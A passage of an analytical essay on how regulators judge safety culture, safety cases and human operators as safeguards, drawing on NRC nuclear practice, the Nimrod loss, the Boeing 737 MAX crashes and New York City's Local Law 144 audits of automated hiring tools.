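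INSAG's definition of safety culture is about as open to interpretation as "adequate protection", since someone still has to judge how much attention an issue warrants. INSAG accepted that attitudes are intangible and proposed judging them by their "tangible manifestations". It also expected every organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of about 140 questions, some of which are much easier to audit than others.

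| INSAG's question, in short | Evidence an auditor could use | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the senior shift worker's time goes on administration? | Time records | How much is too much |
| Can maintenance staff describe recent breaches of the plant's operating limits? | Interviews, compared with the plant's log | How many staff should be able to |
| What would an operator do about a step in a procedure that looked wrong? | Interviews or a simulator | Whether the operator would do it under pressure |
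| Are control room staff watchful and alert at all times? | Observation | How they behave when nobody is observing |

INSAG defined safety culture and suggested evidence for it, but set no pass mark. It meant its questions for self-examination, not as a "Yes/No checklist". This was reasonable, because INSAG held that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically, and a checklist can encourage that. But without a pass mark, inspectors had little to enforce. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

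### What American inspectors began to record

In early 2002, leaking boric acid was found to have eaten a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole measured 4 by 5 inches and went 6 inches through the carbon steel to the stainless steel liner. An NRC team found that evidence of corrosion had existed since at least 1998, and that the owner had not properly removed acid deposits from the lid.

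Until the discovery, NRC inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance "green", the best colour, a member said at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that inspectors knew about signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The GAO also faulted the NRC for not making plant owners cultivate a safety culture, CBS News reported.

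In August 2004 the NRC's commissioners told the agency's staff to address safety culture more fully in their oversight of reactors. If a plant's performance had slipped far enough, the staff also had to decide whether the plant needed a separate evaluation of its safety culture. The commissioners ruled out surveys of plant workers, so inspectors had to rely on their own observations and other indicators.

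NRC staff collected possible signs of safety culture from industry and international sources, then screened them. According to *Safety Culture Components* (Gramm, 2006), a sign had to fall within the NRC's jurisdiction, be readily available or apply to most plants, indicate safety culture, and be unambiguous. Only one of these tests was about whether a sign indicated safety culture. The others were about whether the NRC could use it, so an important but ambiguous sign could be dropped. Thirteen components remained after the screening, nine of them linked to areas that inspectors already tracked across the whole plant.

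Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe how inspectors applied the system around 2010:

1. An inspector records a deficiency, for example that a worker did maintenance without an approved work order.
2. The inspector judges what contributed most to it. If the cause may affect other work too, such as poor control of work orders, the inspector gives the finding a label called a cross-cutting aspect.
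3. If four or more findings receive the same label within 12 months, they form a theme.
4. NRC staff consider whether the plant is doing enough about the theme. If not, they declare a "substantive cross-cutting issue".

Anyone can check the count of four, but inspectors must use discretion to choose the label and judge the plant's response. Two inspectors could agree that the work order was missing and disagree about why. The count is also slow, because a plant has to make at least four similar mistakes before a theme appears. Inspectors were tracking cross-cutting problems before 2004, and the changes tied that work more closely to safety culture. GAO's 2006 audit, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the changes the NRC's first major step towards fixing a significant weakness.

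### Why the traits are not a rule

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) covers everyone the agency regulates, including hospitals and industrial radiographers. It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff together commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits, such as respect at work and freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC added the ninth, a "questioning attitude", late in the process to deal with complacency.

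A policy statement sets out what the NRC expects, but the NRC cannot enforce it. One commenter called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad performance standards. The NRC replied that such comments misunderstood or disregarded the purpose of a policy statement. It said it could still write a rule later, but believed a policy statement was a more effective way to engage the organisations concerned. It also left out instructions for implementation, because these would be more complex in some settings than others.

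Another reason was probably that the traits would be hard to enforce. The NRC said it could monitor what people and organisations do and compare it with requirements, but that it "will not monitor or trend values". It defined a trait as a pattern of "thinking, feeling, and behaving", and said it had not developed the traits for inspections. An inspector can show that a worker had no work order, but would struggle to defend a penalty for insufficient "trust and respect".

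Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained that the NRC had declared safety culture "swell" without requiring it. This fairly describes the policy statement but not everything the NRC did. In another post, *Chillin' at the NRC*, he acknowledged that the agency had made the owners of Davis-Besse and two other troubled sites resolve the cultural problems they had identified. He added that the NRC's own staff surveys resembled those from troubled plants, with 39 out of 100 workers doubting that they could take the truth up the chain of command, though nobody required the NRC to fix this.

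### What surveys can predict

The commissioners had ruled out surveys for inspections, but researchers could still study whether survey answers correlated with plant performance. Of these researchers, Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owned the survey data. In the summer of 2010, the survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen workers. Usable answers came from 2,876 of them at 63 sites, which were 97% of the sites operating in the United States.

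Workers rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. Morrow and colleagues cut the list from 110 statements to 60, grouped those into nine factors and averaged the answers at each site. They then compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives some of the correlations with the overall score. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative correlation here means sites with higher scores had fewer problems.

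| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

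*Statistically significant.

Thirteen of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, far more than the one or so expected by chance. They ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them gives the share of variation that each pair of measures has in common, about 7% to 20%.

Suppose an inspector picked the 16 sites with the lowest survey scores, about a quarter of the total. If survey scores and emergency shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 between them would mean that six or seven of those sites were also among the 16 with the most shutdowns, compared with four if the inspector chose at random. The survey would help the inspector decide where to look first, but more than half of the sites chosen this way would not be among the worst for shutdowns.

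The correlations do not show that a better culture caused better performance. Repeated shutdowns and extra inspections could make workers think less of their plant's culture, or a shortage of money could damage both morale and equipment. The 2011 figures are slightly stronger evidence because they came after the survey, but a plant that performed badly in 2010 may have continued to do so. Some measures also overlap with culture by design, since inspectors assign cross-cutting aspects partly to detect the same problems. Morrow and colleagues called their findings exploratory and wanted repeated surveys over several years.

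Of the nine factors, personal responsibility did particularly badly. Statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relation to most measures of performance. Nearly everyone agrees with a flattering statement about themselves. Questions about whether colleagues had a questioning attitude were more informative, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations to the NRC. Self-assessment may be just as unhelpful for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), another state of mind that a standard calls for people to test.

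Morrow and colleagues also note that there is no established threshold for a "healthy" safety culture, and that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe.

### When the paperwork replaces the thing

*The Audit Society*, by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gives a general reason to distrust proxies. It describes an "explosion" of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors in these fields often cannot judge the work directly, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation then produces the records that the auditors need.

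Power saw two ways for this to go wrong. Staff may keep the records separate from the real work, which carries on as before. Or the records may start to shape the work, so that staff neglect whatever leaves no trace. Either way, people can feel reassured by the audit without learning much about what they wanted to know.

The loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military patrol aircraft, is a good test of this argument. It caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot air duct and ignited. The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a document meant to identify and assess the hazards and show how they were controlled. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

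The review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct, and had given its customer the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's project team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

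Much of this fits Power's account. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the result "paper safety". Engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. He found that audits of military safety cases generally looked at process rather than substance. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

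But BAE's own reports listed the fatal hazard as open, so an adviser who read them carefully could have found it. The Nimrod case therefore shows the danger of an independent check that exists only in name. It is weaker evidence that checking documents cannot work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, renaming them "Risk Cases" and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them.

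A single notorious failure, such as Nimrod, cannot show how often safety cases fail. Responding to a paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson that criticised safety cases, Wilkinson objected that it gave Nimrod too much weight and that published data from North Sea oil and gas did not support her criticism. But the evidence for safety cases is also thin. *Safety Cases*, a paper from a British network of safety engineers, reports that very little research has evaluated whether they work. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) presents a model in which auditing does not necessarily undermine what it checks and may improve it.

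### What an informed inspector can still catch

Defenders of indirect signs can point out that there were warnings in both the Davis-Besse and Nimrod cases. Inspectors knew about the leaks and corrosion at Davis-Besse, and BAE had recorded the Nimrod's fire hazard, but the people with the evidence either did not understand it or did not read it. Better-informed inspectors who sampled the work itself might have caught the decline without measuring attitudes directly. The survey results somewhat support this argument, since sites that scored lower in 2010 tended to be under closer NRC supervision in 2011.

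Hindsight makes the argument look stronger than it is. Investigators start from an accident and trace the warnings back, but they rarely count the plants and aircraft that had similar warnings and no accident. A sign that is also common among safe plants would produce many false alarms. This matters less if a bad sign only leads an inspector to look more closely, as four similar findings did in the NRC's system. It becomes much more important if a company needs a good sign to pass, because the company then has a strong incentive to improve the sign in the cheapest way.

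Inspectors can also choose signs that are hard to fake. A mechanic who is asked whether safety comes first will almost certainly say yes. INSAG's question about recent breaches of operating limits is better, because an inspector can compare the answer with the plant's log. If the log records three breaches that nobody on the shift has heard of, signed training records should give the inspector little reassurance.

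## When a pilot or plant operator may count as a safeguard

Many safety analyses assume that a person will deal with a failure. Engineers call this taking "credit" for the action, since the person does a job that an automatic system or a physical barrier would otherwise have to do. Auditors can easily time how long a control room crew takes to open a valve, whereas they struggle to measure the crew's attitude to safety. Nuclear regulators have developed fairly detailed ways to test whether the credit is justified. Aviation regulators relied more on assumptions about how pilots would react, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that these assumptions could be badly wrong.

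### Operators or automatic systems

In 1978 the NRC recognized that its rules lacked a criterion for when a plant could rely on operators and when it had to automate. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the example of reactors whose emergency cooling first draws water from a storage tank. After a pipe break, operators at some plants had to switch the system to recirculated water before the tank ran dry, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

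After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the agency's action plan included simulator studies and analyses of operators' tasks, partly to develop the missing criterion. In 1982 NRC staff assumed that automatic safety controls would fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later. Automating some of these actions would cost an estimated $72 million across 143 plants. The staff warned that their cost-benefit comparison could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100 in either direction.

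The agency closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement. It decided that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

Industry had a standard for the same decision, ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets how much time a design must give operators before its safety analysis can count on them to act. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, these times are minimum values for designers and do not predict how fast operators will act. If a design cannot allow that much time, its owner has to automate the action or change the design. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track the times.

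### A person in place of a fire barrier

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables for both a safety system and its backup. The NRC then required plants to separate such cables in one of three ways: a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour barrier with detectors and automatic fire suppression, or a clear gap of more than 6.1 metres with the same equipment.

In the early 1990s a widely used barrier material, Thermo-Lag, was found not to last as long as required. Some plants planned to send operators to work valves and switches by hand during a fire instead of replacing the material or separating the cables. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that unapproved plans like these broke the rules, and an industry representative replied that they were widespread. The agency started to write criteria for such plans into a regulation, but gave up because the regulation would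 not have significantly reduced the number of exemption requests. In 2007 it published the criteria as a guide for its own reviewers, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*.

The guide calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions, "with a high success rate". A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. The guide gives no number for a "high" success rate, so "high" remains an open term.

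To judge an action, a reviewer compares two times. The time available runs from the first cue to the moment when damage occurs if nobody acts. The time required covers everything the crew has to do:

1. notice the cue
2. diagnose the problem
3. decide what to do and tell the right person
4. collect tools and protective gear, and travel to the equipment
5. carry out the action and check that it worked.

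The time required plus a margin must not exceed the time available. The plant must also show that the fire will not damage the equipment or instruments the operator needs, that the route is passable, and that radios work in the noise. Operators need a written procedure and training. Nobody can count as both the operator and a member of the fire brigade for the same fire.

At least one established crew, chosen at random, then has to demonstrate the action with the minimum number of staff. If the crew cannot finish in time, the plant can change the task, for example by storing tools next to the valve, or go back to a physical barrier.

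Plants have to do a lot of work to apply this. The ninth revision of one plant's evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long. It includes estimates of how quickly smoke detectors would respond, photographs of the equipment that operators would handle, and plans of the areas where a fire might start.

### How large a margin

A demonstration leaves out much of what makes a real fire difficult. The plant cannot fill a corridor with toxic smoke, and an operator may have to mime turning a valve that is in use. A real crew might encounter a locked door or a stiff handwheel, and some people work more slowly in breathing apparatus. The margin has to cover these difficulties and ordinary differences between crews.

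The NRC found no usable data for calculating a margin. It considered the times in the 1994 standard too broad, probably too cautious for most fire actions, and lacking a clear technical basis. So in 2004 it asked six experts to estimate how much various difficulties would slow a crew. Their answers suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so a crew that took 15 minutes would need 30 minutes available. The guide describes this work as an illustration and does not require a factor of two.

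The experts discussed a target of 95% confidence that crews would fail no more than once in 100 attempts, but decided that a numerical goal was impractical. The calculation used earlier for software shows that demonstrating this rate would take about 300 attempts without a failure, and no plant has 300 crews to test. Five successful attempts would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 45%. The guide describes extra time as a "surrogate" for the missing evidence.

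### A worked example

Suppose a fire stops the cooling to a pump, and an operator has to open a valve by hand to restore it. The plant calculates that the pump will fail 30 minutes after the first alarm. In a demonstration, five crews take 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18 minutes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Fastest crew (minutes) | Slowest crew (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
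| Diagnose the problem | 3 | 6 |
| Decide and brief the operator | 1 | 2 |
| Collect tools and walk to the valve | 4 | 5 |
| Open the valve and check the flow | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **12** | **18** |

Diagnosis accounts for half of the difference between the crews, which is a reason to include it in the test rather than start timing when the operator leaves the control room.

The plant then adds nine minutes for what the demonstration left out: three for breathing apparatus, two for a stiff valve, two for a blocked route and two for crews slower than any tested.

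| Method | Time needed (minutes) | Verdict with 30 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest crew, no margin | 18 | Feasible, but reliability not shown |
| Slowest crew plus itemised allowances | 27 | Pass |
| Fastest crew, doubled | 24 | Pass |
| Middle crew, doubled | 30 | Pass, just |
| Slowest crew, doubled | 36 | Fail |

The action is clearly feasible. It is also reliable if the reviewer accepts the nine minutes, but that conclusion depends on four estimates. If the reviewer instead doubled the time of one randomly chosen crew, the plant would pass if that crew was among the three fastest and fail otherwise. Doubling the slowest crew's time is the most cautious method, but it counts some of the variation between crews twice.

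A sensible plant manager would try to avoid the argument by storing the tools beside the valve. If that saved three minutes, the slowest crew would take 15 minutes and pass even with the time doubled.

The 30-minute estimate needs as much scrutiny as the crews' times. The NRC wants it to allow for fast-growing fires and slow detectors. If the pump could fail after 25 minutes, the itemised method would also give a failing result. According to the guide, its pass-or-fail approach may not work at all when the time available is short and the task is complicated.

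### Testing the whole control room

An operator who can open one valve in time may fail to do so when several other things need attention. The NRC's 2012 *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* asks applicants to consider all of a person's duties together, because tasks that are reasonable separately can interfere with each other. It suggests automating actions that need a very fast response, great precision or constant repetition, and leaving people the tasks that require judgement. People should also stay involved enough to know the plant's condition in case they have to take over.

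For a new control room, or a change that significantly affects operators' tasks, the applicant has to test the people, screens, alarms and procedures together, normally in a simulator. The NRC sets conditions that make the test harder to rig:

- The team running the test must have had no part in the design.
- The participants should be typical of the plant's operators. Trainers, engineers and crews chosen for being especially good do not qualify.
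- Participants receive normal training but no practice on the test scenarios.
- The simulator should match the real control room closely, including its noise and the delays in its displays.
- The applicant must say in advance which measures decide whether the design passes, and what result each one requires.

The tests measure whether the reactor stays safe, as well as the operators' workload, mistakes and "situation awareness", meaning how well their picture of the plant matches its real condition. Testers can give operators a questionnaire on situation awareness and compare the answers with what observers saw. If the two disagree, the applicant should find out why. The applicant must fix any problem that caused a failure on a pass/fail measure before the design can be accepted.

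Applicants still have a lot of discretion over the pass marks, which they can base on an engineering calculation, an existing control room, or just expert judgement. The draft AI standard similarly lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the NRC's reviewers see the scenarios and pass marks, and reject a plan that only promises to work these out later.

Simulators also have limits. The NRC asks applicants to record how a test differed from real operation, and gives the example of a test with no conflicts between production and safety. Shutting down a simulated reactor costs the owner nothing, so a crew may do it sooner than it would at a real plant.

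### How pilots can lower a failure's severity class

Pilots often have only seconds to respond to a failure. The manufacturer usually credits their actions in the safety analysis when it decides how severe a failure would be. The FAA lists the crew's ability to recognise a failure and limit its effects as one factor that can reduce the failure's severity.

If pilots can easily correct a failure, its main effect may be extra work for them, and the manufacturer can class it as major. If they cannot, the same failure may be catastrophic, and it must then meet a probability limit 10,000 times lower and the rule against single failures. Assuming that pilots will correct the failure can therefore remove the need for a backup sensor.

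This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

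Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the reasoning in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and use the electric trim switches to reset the stabiliser. If the stabiliser kept moving, it expected them to follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut off power to its motor. Boeing assumed that none of these actions would require exceptional skill or strength.

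Boeing also assumed that pilots would do this quickly. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 final report, the FAA's guidance allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and reached the limit after a little over nine.

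The NTSB found a further weakness in Boeing's simulator tests. Boeing had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause this movement, so the pilots did not have to deal with the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight, which warns of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain repeatedly trimmed it back up, but MCAS activated again five seconds after each correction. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

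A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They took more than three minutes to cut off power to the stabiliser motor, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the crew cut off power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft's high speed put too much force on the stabiliser for them to turn the wheel. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

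One of the three crews that faced this failure recovered. In the NRC's terms, that showed the response was feasible but not that it was reliable.

Mechanics and pilots arguably share some of the blame. Lion Air's mechanics had fitted a faulty sensor and failed to detect the fault. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at take-off power, which increased the speed and made the hand wheel harder to turn. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. These points help explain the crashes, but they do little to justify the severity class, because a safety analysis has to consider how ordinary crews will behave when several alarms sound at once, including mistakes like leaving the power too high.

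### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. The most urgent was to have Boeing reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts they might face. The NTSB wanted manufacturers of other airliners to do the same. It also wanted the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions, with help from human factors experts, and to write those methods into its rules. It recommended standards for cockpit systems that would help pilots work out which of several alerts mattered most.

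Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose gets too high. It can no longer push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator. Most of these changes make the aircraft depend less on its pilots, which is probably safer than relying on training alone.

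The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed by Congress in December 2020, required the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant design changes. It also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking alerts. In 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX models from the deadline, but required other improvements, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

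The FAA says its 2024 circular carries out the instruction on response times. Several parts of the circular bear directly on what went wrong with MCAS:

- A manufacturer that relies on pilots should also work out what happens if they respond late, wrongly or not at all.
- It should consider how many failures the crew may be dealing with at once.
- A warning should be clear, and should come while the crew and aircraft can still prevent a catastrophe.
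- Credit requires that the action does not get in the way of other safety tasks or need exceptional skill or strength.
- Crew action "should not be used in lieu of appropriate system design".

This is a clear improvement on assuming a prompt response, but it is less demanding than the nuclear approach. The circular's guidance on crew actions sets no minimum number of crews to test and no time margin, and simulator and flight tests still only supplement specialists' review. When checking the response, a manufacturer may assume that all indications work except those affected by the failure. That would be risky if the manufacturer overlooked a sensor shared by several systems, although the circular's guidance includes a separate analysis of shared sensors.

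Another rule, section 25.1302, requires cockpit equipment to give pilots the controls and information they need for their tasks, in a clear form and in time to use them. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help pilots manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect in service, for example by making a wrong setting easy to notice and reverse. The rule does not cover poor manual flying or deliberate wrongdoing. "Predictable" is open to interpretation, but it would be hard to call a function predictable if pilots had never heard of it.

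### Conditions for counting a person

Together, the nuclear and aviation guidance suggests seven conditions that an analysis should meet before it counts a person as a safeguard. The MAX assumption fully met only one of them.

| Condition | What an assessor can check | The MAX before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| A defined event | The analysis states what fails and what else that failure causes | Partly met: Boeing tested the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure behind it |
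| A cue | People can detect the event among other alarms | Not met: the trim wheel moved, but several misleading alerts competed for attention |
| Enough time | Measured response time plus a margin fits within the time available | Not met: the assumed response took seconds, and the crew that recovered took minutes |
| Authority | The person may act without waiting for permission | Met: pilots could cut off the motor themselves |
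| Working means | The controls work in the conditions the event creates | Partly met: the cut-off switches worked, but the hand wheel could be too stiff at high speed |
| Training | People have practised the response | Not met: crews knew the general procedure, but their manuals did not explain MCAS |
| A representative test | Ordinary crews succeed under realistic conditions | Not met: Boeing's tests left out the other alerts |

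Authority is probably the easiest condition to write into a rule, because a company can meet it by writing a job description or installing a switch. But authority is of little use without the other conditions. The pilots of both crashed aircraft had full authority to stop the stabiliser, but they had to understand what was happening before they could use that authority.

The cue is harder to provide. The NRC warns that operators are more likely to miss a change that sets off no alarm, such as an indicator light that switches from "open" to "closed". It suggests posting someone to watch the equipment or adding frequent checks to the procedure. The nuclear method still depends on knowing when the cue appears, because it measures the available time from that moment. An AI system that gives a plausible but wrong answer may provide no cue. An assessor would then have to decide when a competent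 overseer should have noticed the error before anyone could measure whether the overseer acted in time.

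## How New York's hiring law left human involvement loosely defined

New York City gave employers credit for human involvement on much easier terms than nuclear regulators, who let a plant count on its operators only if a crew has shown that it can do the job. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but only where an employer uses them to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". If people make enough of the decision themselves, the employer has no duties under the law, and in practice the employer judges whether they do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight.

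### An audit without a pass mark

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation about candidates for a job or promotion. An employer that uses one must:

- get an independent auditor to test it for bias no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the results
- tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it on them.

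The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main calculation, the impact ratio, as the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most selected group. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

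Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 would not stop the employer from using the tool after publishing that figure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rule leaves auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

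### What counts as "substantially" assisting

The department's 2023 rule says that a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion if the employer does any of the following:

1. relies on the tool's output alone
2. uses the output alongside other criteria and gives it more weight than any other single criterion
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions that came from other factors, including a person's decision.

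This looks much more precise than "substantially", but some invented cases show how easily an employer can end up on either side of it.

| How the employer decides | Covered by the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|
| Tool's score only | Yes |
| Score 40%, interview 30%, work experience 30% | Yes, the score has the largest weight |
| Score 40%, recruiter's overall view of interview and experience 60% | No |
| Score 50%, interview 50% | No, the weights are equal |
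| Mainly the interview, but a low score overrules the recruiter's approval | Yes |

The second and third employers could make the same decision about every candidate. The third has combined two criteria into one, and the rule does not define what a criterion is. The fourth gives the score more weight than the second does, but does not have to get an audit.

Few recruiters write down what percentage weight they give a tool's score. An employer can say that its staff consider the score "along with other factors", and an inspector would have to work out how much the score influenced them. Records might help. If they show that a recruiter almost always follows the tool's ranking, that suggests heavy reliance, though the recruiter and the tool could also independently prefer the same candidates.

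The rule therefore gives employers an incentive to add a nominal human reviewer. One public commenter on the draft rule claimed that recruiters typically scan a CV for ten seconds. At that speed, one person could look at 1,000 applications in under three hours. The employer could then say that it no longer relied on the score alone and gave it no more weight than the reviewer's impression. The definition does not require the reviewer to have enough time, understand the score or ever disagree with it.

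The rule does reject one version of this argument. An employer that uses a tool to screen CVs and schedule interviews needs an audit even if people make the final hiring decision. If the tool rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants before anyone reads their applications, carefully interviewing the other 100 does not exempt the employer, because it relied on the tool alone to reject the 900. To argue that the law does not apply, the employer would need a person at the screening stage too.

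### Why the city narrowed the definition

The city drafted its rule three times. The department said it had changed the definition of a covered tool in the second version, in December 2022, "to ensure greater focus". But the final version widened the range of techniques that count as machine learning or statistical modelling.

The original proposal aimed to cover most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS (*Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

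Employers had good reason to worry about the burden. In a comment on the city's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* rule, the hospital group NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, about 29 for each, and needed data analytics to process them. It objected mainly to the ten-day notice, which it said would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter wanted the city to remove "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law and keep only AI and machine learning. The commenter who mentioned ten-second CV scans argued that human screening is itself biased and leaves no record to audit, so a law that discouraged tools could make hiring less fair.

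There is also a reasonable argument for basing the law's scope on how much a tool influences hiring decisions. A biased score does less harm if recruiters give it little weight, and a law that covers only heavy reliance encourages employers to rely on scores less. But this works only if someone can tell whether an employer has reduced its reliance or just described its process differently.

### A search of 391 employers

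The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. That autumn, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, in a study published as *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses.

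The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. In all, they confirmed that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had a notice.

Wright and colleagues refused to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. They listed seven reasons why a searcher might find nothing, and those reasons have quite different legal consequences under the law and the 2023 rule.

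| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no covered tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
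| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers called this "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

Later figures have the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. This software often includes automated screening, but nobody outside the companies knows how many use it in a way the law covers.

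### What the state's auditors found

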